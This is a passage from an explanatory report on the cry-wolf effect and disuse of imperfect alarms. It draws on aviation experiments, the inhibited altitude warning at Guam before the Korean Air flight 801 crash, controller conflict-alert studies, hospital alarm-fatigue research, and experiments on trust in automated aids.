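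The pilots did better with more false alarms. Their sensitivity rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their average tracking error fell from 274 to 245. They responded about a second more slowly in some conditions, though not overall, which suggests a mild cry-wolf effect. The second alert was slightly more accurate than the first, but Wickens and Colcombe doubt that this explains such a large improvement and leave much of it unexplained.

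Trading misses for false alarms was unusually favourable here because about half of the aircraft were real conflicts. Based on the counts for the two-state alert, lowering the threshold reduced the share of alarms that were true only from 78% to 72%, and raised the share of silences that were correct from 71% to 82%. Each avoided miss added one false alarm. In the rare-event example at the start, catching two more events added about 90 false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to detectors whose alarms are mostly false.

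### The 70% figure

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), a widely cited paper by Wickens and Dixon, combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable a detector must be to help people. As Schuler summarises it, they compared people's performance with and without an aid, and fitted a line relating the difference to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all its judgements that were correct. The line crossed zero at about 70%, so people generally did better with an aid more reliable than that and worse with a less reliable one. When an aid was poor, people tended to keep up their performance on their other task at the expense of the aided one.

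In principle, an operator could avoid this loss by ignoring a bad aid. Wickens and Colcombe put the crossing point nearer 75% and note that people may keep relying on an aid below that point even when they would do better to ignore it. The students with the false-alarm aid did this when they accepted a third of its false alarms.

The 70% figure is an average, and reliability accounted for only 41% of the variation between results. An aid that is right 65% of the time may still help someone who, working alone, could do little better than guess, while one that is right 80% of the time may hinder an expert. The synthesis also did not separate people who could check the aid's judgements from those who could not. In the studies that Schuler pooled, people changed from mostly checking alarms to mostly obeying them when about 70% of alarms were true. That figure is a predictive value, which counts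 only alarms, whereas the synthesis's 70% is a share of all the aid's judgements. The data on checking alarms also came from only three studies.

For rare events, overall reliability is almost no guide to whether a detector is useful. The detector in the rare-event example is right in 99% of cases, far above the supposed limit, but only 8% of its alarms are true. A detector that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of the same cases.

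## Two air traffic control alarms, one switched off and one still heeded

The minimum safe altitude warning alerts an air traffic controller when an aircraft is too close to the ground or soon will be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, silenced the warning around the airport on Guam, a US island territory in the western Pacific, because it gave so many nuisance alarms. As a result, it could almost never sound for two and a half years in the 1990s. In August 1997 an airliner flew into a hill on Guam.

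Controllers on the US mainland had a similar problem with the conflict alert, an alarm for aircraft that are about to pass too close to each other. Researchers found that nearly half of these alarms at five centres were false, yet the controllers seem to have kept responding to the true ones.

### What the altitude warning does

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) prompted the FAA to develop the warning after an airliner crashed near Miami in December 1972. Before the crash, a controller noticed that the radar display showed the aircraft at only 900 feet and asked the crew how they were doing. The controller knew that the equipment sometimes showed wrong information for a few sweeps and, after a reassuring answer from the crew, did not think the aircraft was in immediate danger. The FAA began adding the warning to its radar software in 1977.

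The software uses the altitude that each aircraft transmits. The version used around airports, described in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2006), divides the terrain into squares two nautical miles across and gives each a minimum altitude. The alarm goes off if an aircraft is within 500 feet of that minimum, or if the software predicts that the aircraft will be within 300 feet of it in the next 30 seconds. Landing aircraft have to get close to the ground, so different rules apply to them. When the alarm goes off, "LA", for low altitude, flashes beside the aircraft on the controller's display, and a tone sounds, usually for five seconds. The pilots are warned only if a controller decides that the danger is real and radios them.

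### How the FAA silenced the warning at Guam

According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), Guam's system covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar when the FAA installed it in 1990. In March 1993 staff prepared new settings that suppressed every alarm within 54 nautical miles, about 100 km. That left a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area, so no aircraft near the airport could set off the alarm.

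According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), people at the Guam facility, the FAA's regional office and its Technical Center reportedly agreed to the change as a temporary measure until someone found a better fix for the nuisance alarms. Investigators found no document recording the agreement, and the FAA could not tell them the specific reasons for it. The new settings took effect in February 1995.

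The FAA then missed several chances to reverse them. In July 1995 its inspectors noted that the warning was inhibited, but they listed this only for information because the agency had no policy on it. Nobody followed it up. The inspectors also wrote that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots, but nobody could later find that notice. That month the FAA also reviewed Guam as part of a national check of the warning's settings at 190 facilities. The NTSB had asked for the check after a 1994 crash near Washington, and it accepted the FAA's assurance that the work was complete. New software in April 1996 kept the 54-mile setting, and a second inspection report, in April 1997, did not mention it.

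The danger of such settings was already known. In 1989 an airliner descending too early towards Kansas City hit power cables in an area where the FAA had switched off the warning to reduce false alarms. The NTSB urged the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. In January 1994 the NTSB closed that recommendation, satisfied with the FAA's new guidance. The Technical Center delivered the modified software to Guam the same month.

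### Flight 801

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, approached Guam in rain at about 1.40 a.m. on 6 August 1997. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides pilots down at the correct angle, was out of service for rebuilding. The crew could still line up with the runway, but they had to descend in steps, staying above 2,000 feet until they passed a marker and above 1,440 feet until they passed a beacon on Nimitz Hill.

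The captain was tired, had expected to see the runway, and was preoccupied with whether the glideslope was working. He let the aircraft descend below both limits too early. A separate warning system in the cockpit announced the minimum altitude and the first officer called for the captain to abandon the landing, but the captain did not react properly. The aircraft struck the hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

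FAA staff and NTSB investigators later simulated the flight using the warning's original settings. In the simulation, the alarm came as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet, 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was long enough for the approach controller to warn the tower controller, the tower controller to warn the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill.

The message would have had to pass through two people because the approach controller had handed the flight over to the airport tower, which had no working radar display. The approach controller was still responsible for monitoring the flight but had stopped doing so. He said he was busy with other duties, but the transcripts show no activity from 21 seconds before the crash until 83 seconds after it. He also had another display, meant for long-distance traffic, with its own altitude warning that the FAA had not inhibited.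 This warning flashed silently from about six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it, and he did not notice it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. His fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The NTSB also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by deliberately inhibiting the warning and failing to manage the system adequately. A working alarm would have given the controllers a late chance to catch the crew's error.

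### Whether the nuisance alarms were worth enduring

The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that reduced nuisance alarms to about 18 a day. At that rate, controllers would have had about 16,000 nuisance alarms between February 1995 and the crash, and at least one genuine alarm. By the rule used for the chemical plant, answering them all would have been worthwhile if a miss was more than about 16,000 times as bad as a needless check. At ten seconds each, the checks would have taken about 45 hours in total and might have saved 228 lives.

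This estimate is rough because the original settings probably produced more than 18 nuisance alarms a day, and because measuring over a period that ends in a crash overstates how often such crashes happen. But the checks would have been worth making even if they had taken 100 times as long. Switching off the alarm was therefore disuse, provided that controllers would have responded to it, though after thousands of nuisance alarms they might not have.

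An incident on the same hill in December 2002, five years later, gives some reason for doubt. A Philippine Airlines Airbus A330 descended too early on its way to the same runway, this time with the warning on. According to the NTSB, the approach controller's display flashed for 75 seconds, longer than the warning flight 801 would have had, and the tone sounded for five seconds. The controller heard it but called neither the tower nor the crew, wrongly believing that it would sound again if the danger continued. She told investigators that the alarms "go off all the time". The tower controller did not remember any alarm. The aircraft hit power lines at the top of the hill, and the crew climbed away because of a warning in their own cockpit, clearing houses and the ground by about 30 feet.

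The NTSB's conclusion that 64 seconds would have been enough for flight 801 therefore looks optimistic, because the controllers might not have passed on the warning even though they would have had time to. Controllers sometimes ignore a working alarm, but it still offers more protection than one that cannot sound.

### Alarms that sounded before accidents

The NTSB described the 2002 incident in a letter to the FAA about 11 accidents. In several of them, the software raised an alarm in time but the controllers did not warn the pilots. In February 2006, two small aircraft collided near El Cajon, California, after a conflict alert had flashed for about 40 seconds. The three controllers whose displays showed it said they had not seen or heard an alert, although the tone can be heard in the background of a radio call from one of their positions.

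When investigators asked controllers why they had missed alarms, they repeatedly mentioned the number of nuisance alarms. That fits the cry-wolf effect, but a controller who has missed an alarm has a motive for blaming the alarm. The alarms also had other faults. The tone stopped after a few seconds whether or not anyone had responded, it was hard to tell where it came from, and the tones for low altitude and for conflicts were very similar. Accident investigations also cannot establish how often controllers ignore true alarms, because nobody investigates the alarms that controllers answered in time.

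Making the alarm less sensitive can also make its warnings come too late. To limit nuisance alarms from pilots landing by sight, the FAA had set the warning to tolerate lower approaches. The software could not apply a stricter limit to pilots landing by instruments in cloud. In November 2004 a business jet in cloud near Houston hit a light pole and crashed only 11.5 seconds after the alarm began, too soon for the controller's prompt response to prevent it.

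### Conflict alerts at five centres

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined how controllers usually respond to alarms, using radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five centres that handle aircraft between airports. The researchers recorded whether each alarm was true, meaning that two aircraft were about to come closer than the rules allow. They also recorded whether and how quickly an aircraft changed its path in response, and whether the two aircraft did come too close.

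Overall, 47% of the alarms were false. The journal version of the study, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), gives a figure of 45%, ranging from 28% at one centre to 58% at another. Controllers at the centres with more false alarms did not miss more true alarms or answer them later, which is evidence against a cry-wolf effect. Aircraft also did not come too close more often at those centres.

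More alarms went unanswered at centres with more false alarms, but there was no sign that the unanswered alarms were true. Controllers who could perfectly tell true alarms from false ones would produce the same pattern, leaving 28% of alarms unanswered at the centre with the fewest false alarms and 58% at the centre with the most.

The controllers also often acted before the alarm. They kept looking for conflicts themselves and did not treat the lack of an alarm as proof that no conflict existed. But when the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise, they relied more on the system to detect it and complied less with its alarms. This may be because a controller who cannot easily picture a conflict has trouble both foreseeing it and confirming an alarm about it.

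The study was observational, so centres with many false alarms may also have had busier airspace or more experienced controllers, and five centres were too few to separate these influences. The sample contained roughly 270 true alarms, enough to reveal a widespread habit of ignoring them but too few to reveal the kind of rare lapse that precedes an accident. Radar tracks also do not show whether a controller turned an aircraft because of the alarm or had already planned the turn.

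Even at the worst of the five centres, 42% of the alarms were true. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people still mostly answered at once when that share of alarms was true. The result for the five centres therefore doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect among controllers whose alarms are nearly all false.

### Alarms that are true but tell controllers nothing new

A true alarm can still be useless. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, compared radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings at 22 US facilities. The FAA commissioned the study after a collision and a near miss in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alarms.

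| | Conflict alerts | Low-altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No response, centres between airports | 62% | 91% |
| No response, facilities around airports | 44% | 61% |
| Of the responses, share made before the alarm | 67% | 68% |
| Estimated share that were nuisance alarms | 81–87% | 87–97% |

Allendoerfer and colleagues counted a conflict alert as a nuisance alarm if the controller had already dealt with the conflict. This helps explain why their nuisance figure for conflict alerts is so much higher than the 45% that were false at the five centres. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that the controller must have acted beforehand or the problem gone away by itself.

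None of the unanswered alarms ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for letting aircraft get closer to each other or to an obstacle than its rules allow, so controllers were probably right not to respond to most of them. But the percentages imply that there may have been as few as about 375 unanswered alarms, and in a sample that small, a true error rate of up to 0.8% could have produced no errors. Even a much lower rate would matter for an alarm that goes off many times a day across the country.

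These figures are also a possible reason for controllers to treat the two alarms differently. If only 3% to 13% of low-altitude warnings were useful, that rate was in the range where people in the plant experiments often ignored alarms they could not check. Allendoerfer and colleagues did not show that controllers missed warnings for this reason, but they considered the risk serious enough to recommend that the FAA make reducing nuisance alarms a top priority. They also proposed grading alarms by urgency.

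### Later evidence from West Africa and Washington

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 conflict alerts that a West African control system recorded between January and November 2023. Only two alerts were valid. In 229 cases, the system treated one aircraft as two because it failed to match the aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft was broadcasting.

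Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they examined such an alarm before acknowledging it. The other seven said they inhibited the alarms because there were so many. The system had recorded only about one a day, which suggests that the controllers' main objection may have been that the alarms were so rarely true. Diack and colleagues found no incidents resulting from inhibited alarms, and the controllers had other, more accurate tools for spotting conflicts early. But there were only two true alarms in 11 months, too few to show whether people who inhibit alarms miss real conflicts. The survey also relied on controllers' own accounts of what they usually did.

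The deadliest recent US air accident involved a true conflict alert, but it is weak evidence about the effects of false ones. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. NTSB staff (2026) reported that the alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, and that the jet's crew received no advisory about the helicopter. In its press release, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board blamed failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the army. Investigators also thought that controllers had probably become desensitised to the number of near misses at the airport, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. Near misses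 are real dangers, so getting used to them is different from learning that alarms are false.

### Who can tell that an alarm is off

Controllers can check both kinds of alarm quickly because the information they need is usually on the display in front of them. At Guam, the display beside the approach controller would have shown flight 801 passing through 2,000 feet while still almost seven miles from the airport. People in the plant experiments rarely ignored alarms they could check, and the same may be true of controllers at the five centres, who were already watching the aircraft concerned. The Guam controller had stopped watching flight 801 and needed an alarm to make him look, but the FAA had switched that alarm off.

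A controller who ignores an alarm can still answer the next one, and may learn from the mistake if the danger was real. Switching off the warning at Guam affected every controller on every shift and left them no alarms to learn from. Some people at the facility must have known about the change, because the facility had requested it, but investigators found no notice to pilots. The FAA had also taken the warning out of service at Aspen, Colorado, where the mountains caused many false alarms, but in that case it said it had told pilots.

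With the alarm inhibited, the controllers' display looked the same as it would if every aircraft were at a safe height. When the FAA surveyed air traffic personnel after the crash, they said they had to check the alarm's sound at the start of every shift, but hearing the sound did not prove that an aircraft near a hill would trigger the alarm. Staff without training in the software knew little about the alarm's settings, and staff disagreed about who had the authority to change them.

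The FAA also flew aircraft at 23 sites to see whether the warning would respond. According to the NTSB chronology, the test at Florence, South Carolina, revealed another inhibited area that had been unknown. The FAA had been bringing new radars into service without testing the warning on the ground or in the air. It decided to require both tests for every new radar and to repeat them periodically.

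## Hospital monitors whose alarms seldom need action

Nurses get alarms far more often than air traffic controllers do, and a nurse who is with one patient usually cannot see the readings that set off another patient's alarm. On one children's ward, 99% of the alarms about patients' vital signs or heart rhythm needed no action. Hospital staff use the term alarm fatigue for what is mostly the cry-wolf effect. Two studies that filmed nurses at the same hospital reached different conclusions about whether alarm fatigue happens.

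### How a fixed limit produces alarms

A bedside monitor measures heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and compares each reading with lower and upper limits. If a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds, the monitor raises an alarm. It also raises alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and technical problems such as a loose sensor.

Alarm limits start at defaults the hospital chooses for all its patients, and these suit some patients badly. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient in San Francisco with a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The default upper limit was 130. In six days the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and almost as many for the irregular rhythm, which the staff already knew about. These were nuisance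 alarms, and a nurse could have prevented many by raising the limit to 150.

Brief changes in a reading cause nuisance alarms too. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding would have prevented most of the alarms, but it would also have delayed the alarm by 30 seconds in every emergency.

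False alarms usually come from problems such as movement or a weak signal. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a heart trace that looks like a dangerous rhythm.

### Counting alarms in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units, with 77 beds and 461 patients, during March 2013. They counted about 2.56 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

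Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems against the full heart trace and, where necessary, other readings such as blood pressure. They judged 88.8% of them false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. One patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 45% of the alarms checked. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from other patients were also false.

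Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, after leaving out one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. The monitors had raised 3,861 alarms for this rhythm, so only about one in 300 signalled an episode that needed treatment. Those 12 episodes occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

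### Filming nurses' responses

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) tested whether alarms that need no action make nurses slower to respond. At a children's hospital in Philadelphia, they put up to six small cameras in each patient's room and matched the video with the monitor's records. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours. Half the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward.

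The monitors raised 5,070 alarms, of which 2,445 concerned the child's condition rather than the equipment. In intensive care, 24% of these alarms were false, 63% were nuisance alarms and 13% needed action. On the ward, 61% were false, 38% were nuisance alarms and 1% needed action. Better sensors would therefore help mainly on the ward, while intensive care needed alarm limits better suited to its patients.

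When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers measured the time until the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. Nurses usually also received a text message, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor". The table groups these alarms by how many unneeded ones the same child's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

| Unneeded alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Time by which nurses had answered half | Time by which nurses had answered three quarters | Response time estimated by a statistical model |
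|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care, responses slowed steadily as unneeded alarms increased. The ward results were less clear. Nurses' median response time was slightly shorter after 80 or more unneeded alarms than after fewer than 30, but their slowest quarter of responses took much longer. The model's estimated response times rose steadily in both settings, although the difference between the two higher groups was not significant in either.

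This pattern fits the cry-wolf effect, but it has other possible explanations. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A nurse who is busy elsewhere will respond slowly regardless of the number of earlier alarms. Slow responses can also cause more alarms, because a sensor that has slipped off keeps triggering them until someone reattaches it. One visit also counts as the response to every alarm since the nurse left, so the 58 alarms in the ward's highest group may reflect far fewer separate decisions.

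### A larger study with a different result

Bonafide's team then filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit at the same hospital for 551 hours in 2014 and 2015. This time they could adjust for other influences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reported that the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. The study did not cover intensive care, where the earlier effect had been clearest.

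The monitors raised 11,745 alarms, 50 of which needed action. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but it varied greatly with the circumstances.

| Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Any other alarm: 10.4 min |
| Nurse with one patient: 3.5 min | Nurse with more than two patients: 10.6 min |
| Nurse with under a year's experience: 4.4 min | Nurse with a year or more: 8.8 min |
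| Child under the complex care service: 5.3 min | Other children: 11.1 min |
| Child with an earlier alarm that needed intervention: 5.5 min | Child without one: 10.7 min |
| No family in the room: 6.3 min | Family in the room: 11.7 min |

Most of these differences make sense if nurses were estimating how likely an alarm was to matter. A parent at the bedside can call for help, and a child who has already needed help may need it again. Bonafide and colleagues suggested that nurses use rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm signals a threat to life. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) also concluded from observations of nurses at work that they rely on clinical details and context. The first study's inability to adjust for workload matters, given the threefold difference between nurses with one patient and those with more than two.

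The difference by experience could still be a cry-wolf effect that builds up over years instead of hours, or experienced nurses may be better at recognising which alarms can wait. The study cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Nurses answered the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. That suggests good judgement, but the average is based on 50 alarms at most. The way alarms were classified may also have made responses look faster. In the 2015 study, an alarm could count as needing action by leading to an intervention. If the second study used the same rule, an alarm that needed action could have been counted as one that did not because the nurse arrived late and found the child's readings back to normal.

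A much larger set of alarms, from three Swedish emergency departments, also suggests that when alarms are more frequent, staff slow down mainly on the milder ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm severe alarms on the monitor and 132 seconds to confirm milder ones. With 100 more alarms an hour, the median rose by less than a second for severe alarms and by about 21 seconds for milder ones. But staff can confirm an alarm by pressing a button without examining the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true.

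### Whether slow responses are disuse

In the second Philadelphia study, each child's monitor raised about 21 alarms an hour. A nurse with three such patients would face more than 60 an hour, which is too many to answer, and each needless visit would delay another patient's care. Nurses therefore have to choose among alarms, even though a missed cardiac arrest is surely more than 230 times as bad as a needless visit, which is roughly the point at which the rule used for the chemical plant would favor answering every alarm. Responding later to alarms that seem unlikely to matter is not disuse if nurses choose well.

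HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reported that delays had not endangered any of the 100 children. Even if all 50 alarms that needed action had tested the nurses' judgement and none had led to a harmful delay, the true rate of harmful delays could still be about 6%. In the laboratory, people rarely ignored alarms they could check quickly, but a nurse in another room has to walk to the patient to check.

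### Silencing alarms and changing limits

Nurses cannot usually remove a monitor that a physician has ordered, but they can silence it. Drew and colleagues note that staff sometimes silence alarms from the central station without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. One intensive care nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* described an alarm that had been sounding for days, which the nurse silenced without checking. Another recalled a patient whose blood pressure suddenly fell while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so staff noticed late. They resuscitated the patient, who did not recover fully.

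A death that was widely publicized in 2010 led to a federal investigation. The patient's monitor had raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Its evidence was that the nurses did not recall the alarms, but they could also have missed them because they were too busy or out of earshot.

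Widening the limits still lets the alarm sound for more extreme readings, but small changes may prevent few alarms. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (2017) describes a patient whose lower heart rate limit went from 50 to 48 beats a minute after two alarms. The monitor raised another 41 alarms over the next 2.6 hours, many for readings just below 48. Across the patients studied, changing the limits did not significantly reduce alarms, and half the patients had the default limits throughout their intensive care stay.

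A team led by Deborah Whalen at Boston Medical Center made larger changes on one ward. They widened the default heart rate limits and encouraged nurses to fit the settings to each patient, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*. They also turned heart rate warnings that could stop by themselves into crisis alarms that a nurse had to view and act on. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*.

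The hospital attributed no harm to the changes, although a short trial on one ward could easily miss a rare harm. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's director of clinical engineering said that staff responded more once the remaining alarms all called for action, but the director was giving an impression rather than reporting measured response times.

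### Whether fewer alarms bring faster responses

If unneeded alarms make nurses respond slowly, removing them should make nurses respond faster. Two recent studies measured both alarms and responses, but neither is conclusive.

Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied two intensive care units at an Israeli hospital that trained nurses to set alarm limits, previously the physicians' job. In the adult unit, observers counted 305 alarms in 13 half-hour sessions before the change and 128 in 12 sessions afterwards. Staff did not respond to a larger share of the monitor alarms after the change. Their response rate fell from 64% to 45% in the detailed results, although the paper's summary gives an unchanged 50%. In the children's unit, alarms did not become less frequent, and the response rate rose only from 65% to 69%, which could easily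 be chance.

The adult unit's result is weak evidence against the cry-wolf effect. Only 17% of its nurses said they regularly set limits themselves after the training, up from 10%, so something else may have reduced the alarms. The two sets of observations were about a year and a half apart. Although Ron and colleagues left out alarms judged irrelevant or not needing action, they counted even a glance towards the alarm as a response.

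In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) put a laminated card under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit to remind nurses to check the monitor and its settings. After 15 days, repeated alarms had fallen by about 8% for low-priority alarms and 10% for medium-priority ones. Nurses also responded faster, taking 35 seconds instead of 43 for low-priority alarms and 30 instead of 36 for medium-priority ones. The researchers compared this unit with three others that had no card.

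The fall in alarms was small, and a card about alarms could make nurses respond faster even if the number of alarms stayed the same. The comparison is also doubtful because Topçu and colleagues report an identical average response time (56.5 seconds) and spread of times for medium-priority alarms in the comparison units before and after. Two separate 24-hour observations would be very unlikely to produce such a match.

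## Experiments on automated aids that fail on easy targets

The cry-wolf effect depends on how many of a detector's alarms are false, but the other main explanation for disuse concerns which cases the detector gets wrong. A screener may lose little trust in a baggage scanner that misses a knife hidden inside a radio but much more in one that misses a knife lying on top of the clothes, even if both scanners make the same number of errors.

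Most of the early evidence comes from experiments in which people search pictures for a target and an automated aid also labels each picture "present" or "absent". A "present" label corresponds to an alarm and an "absent" label to silence.

### Looking for camouflaged soldiers

The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for three quarters of a second. About half contained a soldier, sometimes in plain view and sometimes well camouflaged. The aid was a computer routine, and the students were told that it scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being.

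Students expected a lot from the aid before they had used it. Dzindolet and colleagues told them it was not perfect and asked how many errors it would make on the next 200 slides. The average guess was 14, which would make the aid right 93% of the time. Other students, who expected to get a previous participant's answers instead, guessed that this person would make 46 errors.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing the aid make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err.

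Some loss of trust was reasonable, because a student who expects 14 errors and sees 50 should think less of the aid. But whether to use the aid depends on whether it does better than the student, which it can do even if it falls well short of expectations.

### Why the same task produced both disuse and misuse

Two findings already mentioned seem to conflict. In one experiment, 67% of students ignored an aid that was more accurate than they were. In another, participants relied on the aid too much more often than too little. They misused it on 27% of the slides where it was wrong and disused it on 13% of the slides where it was right.

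In the second experiment, students saw the aid's verdict first and then took as long as they liked to answer. In the experiments that found disuse, they answered and rated their confidence before seeing the verdict. After all 200 slides, they made a single choice. In one version, they chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct decision. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own decisions.

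Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated cue instead of looking carefully. The aid's verdict can replace the search only if it arrives first. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in more than the order. One measured the aid's influence on each slide, so a student could follow it when unsure and overrule it when confident. The others forced an all-or-nothing choice, so a student who wanted to use the aid only on the difficult slides could not.

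The students' written reasons also suggest that distrust was only part of why they relied on themselves instead of the aid. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt obliged to be paid for their own work, although only nine of 54 students with an automated aid gave a reason of this kind, compared with 24 of 55 who had been paired with a human. The money at stake was also small, so choosing to be judged on one's own work was hardly a serious failure of judgement. If a student was wrong on 20% of slides and the aid on 10%, choosing the aid would raise the expected value of the coupons from $4.00 to $4.50.

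It is unclear whether higher stakes would reduce disuse. The 2001 report predicts that larger rewards and penalties would have done so in these experiments, but also suggests that disuse may be a greater problem in combat, where people are highly motivated to do the task themselves. It mentions interviews in which some soldiers from the 1991 Gulf War said they had turned off their automated systems.

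Both the 27% and the 13% include mistakes the students would have made without any aid, because a student who never looked at the verdict would still sometimes agree with a wrong one. A higher rate of misuse also does not mean that misuse caused more errors. The experiment used aids that were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. If the average rates applied to each aid, the errors over 200 slides would have been roughly as follows.

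| Aid's accuracy | Aid's own errors | Students' errors where the aid was wrong | Students' errors where the aid was right | Students' total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 22 | 16 | 37 |
| 75% | 50 | 14 | 20 | 33 |
| 90% | 20 | 5 | 23 | 29 |

Students with the two weaker aids did better than the aids alone. Students with the best aid would have made fewer errors if they had always agreed with it, and most of their errors were on slides where it was right. So although the experiment found more misuse than disuse, the group with the best aid showed signs of harmful disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students relied no more on the accurate aids than on the inaccurate ones, which is how a good aid ends up underused.

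The photographs included both obvious and hidden soldiers, and the results combine the aid's errors on the two. They therefore do not show whether errors on easy targets discourage operators from using the aid more than errors on hard targets do.

### Separating easy errors from difficult ones

Two studies by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) are the main experimental evidence that an automated aid's errors on easy targets reduce trust. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first study, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for one group and only on difficult trials for another. In the second, the aid erred either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones, and its errors were misses for some participants and false alarms for others.

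In both studies, participants who saw the aid fail on easy targets trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

The first study shows most clearly why this was disuse. One group's aid missed targets only on easy trials and never on difficult ones. Yet on difficult trials, that group disagreed with its aid more than the other group disagreed with an aid that did miss difficult targets.

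Part of that gap could arise without any distrust. A person who doesn't see a well-hidden target will agree with an aid that also misses it, but if the aid finds the target, that person has to either accept a detection they can't confirm or disagree. An aid that is right on difficult trials therefore gives people more occasions to disagree.

But the participants' errors suggest distrust. Those who had seen the aid fail on easy pictures lowered their decision criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target, and so answered "present" more often. This suggests that they were overruling the aid's "absent" answers, as someone who has watched it miss obvious targets might well do. If they had merely failed to see what the aid had found, they would have answered "absent" more often. On a difficult picture, however, a person has little evidence to use, and many of the extra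 reports will be false alarms.

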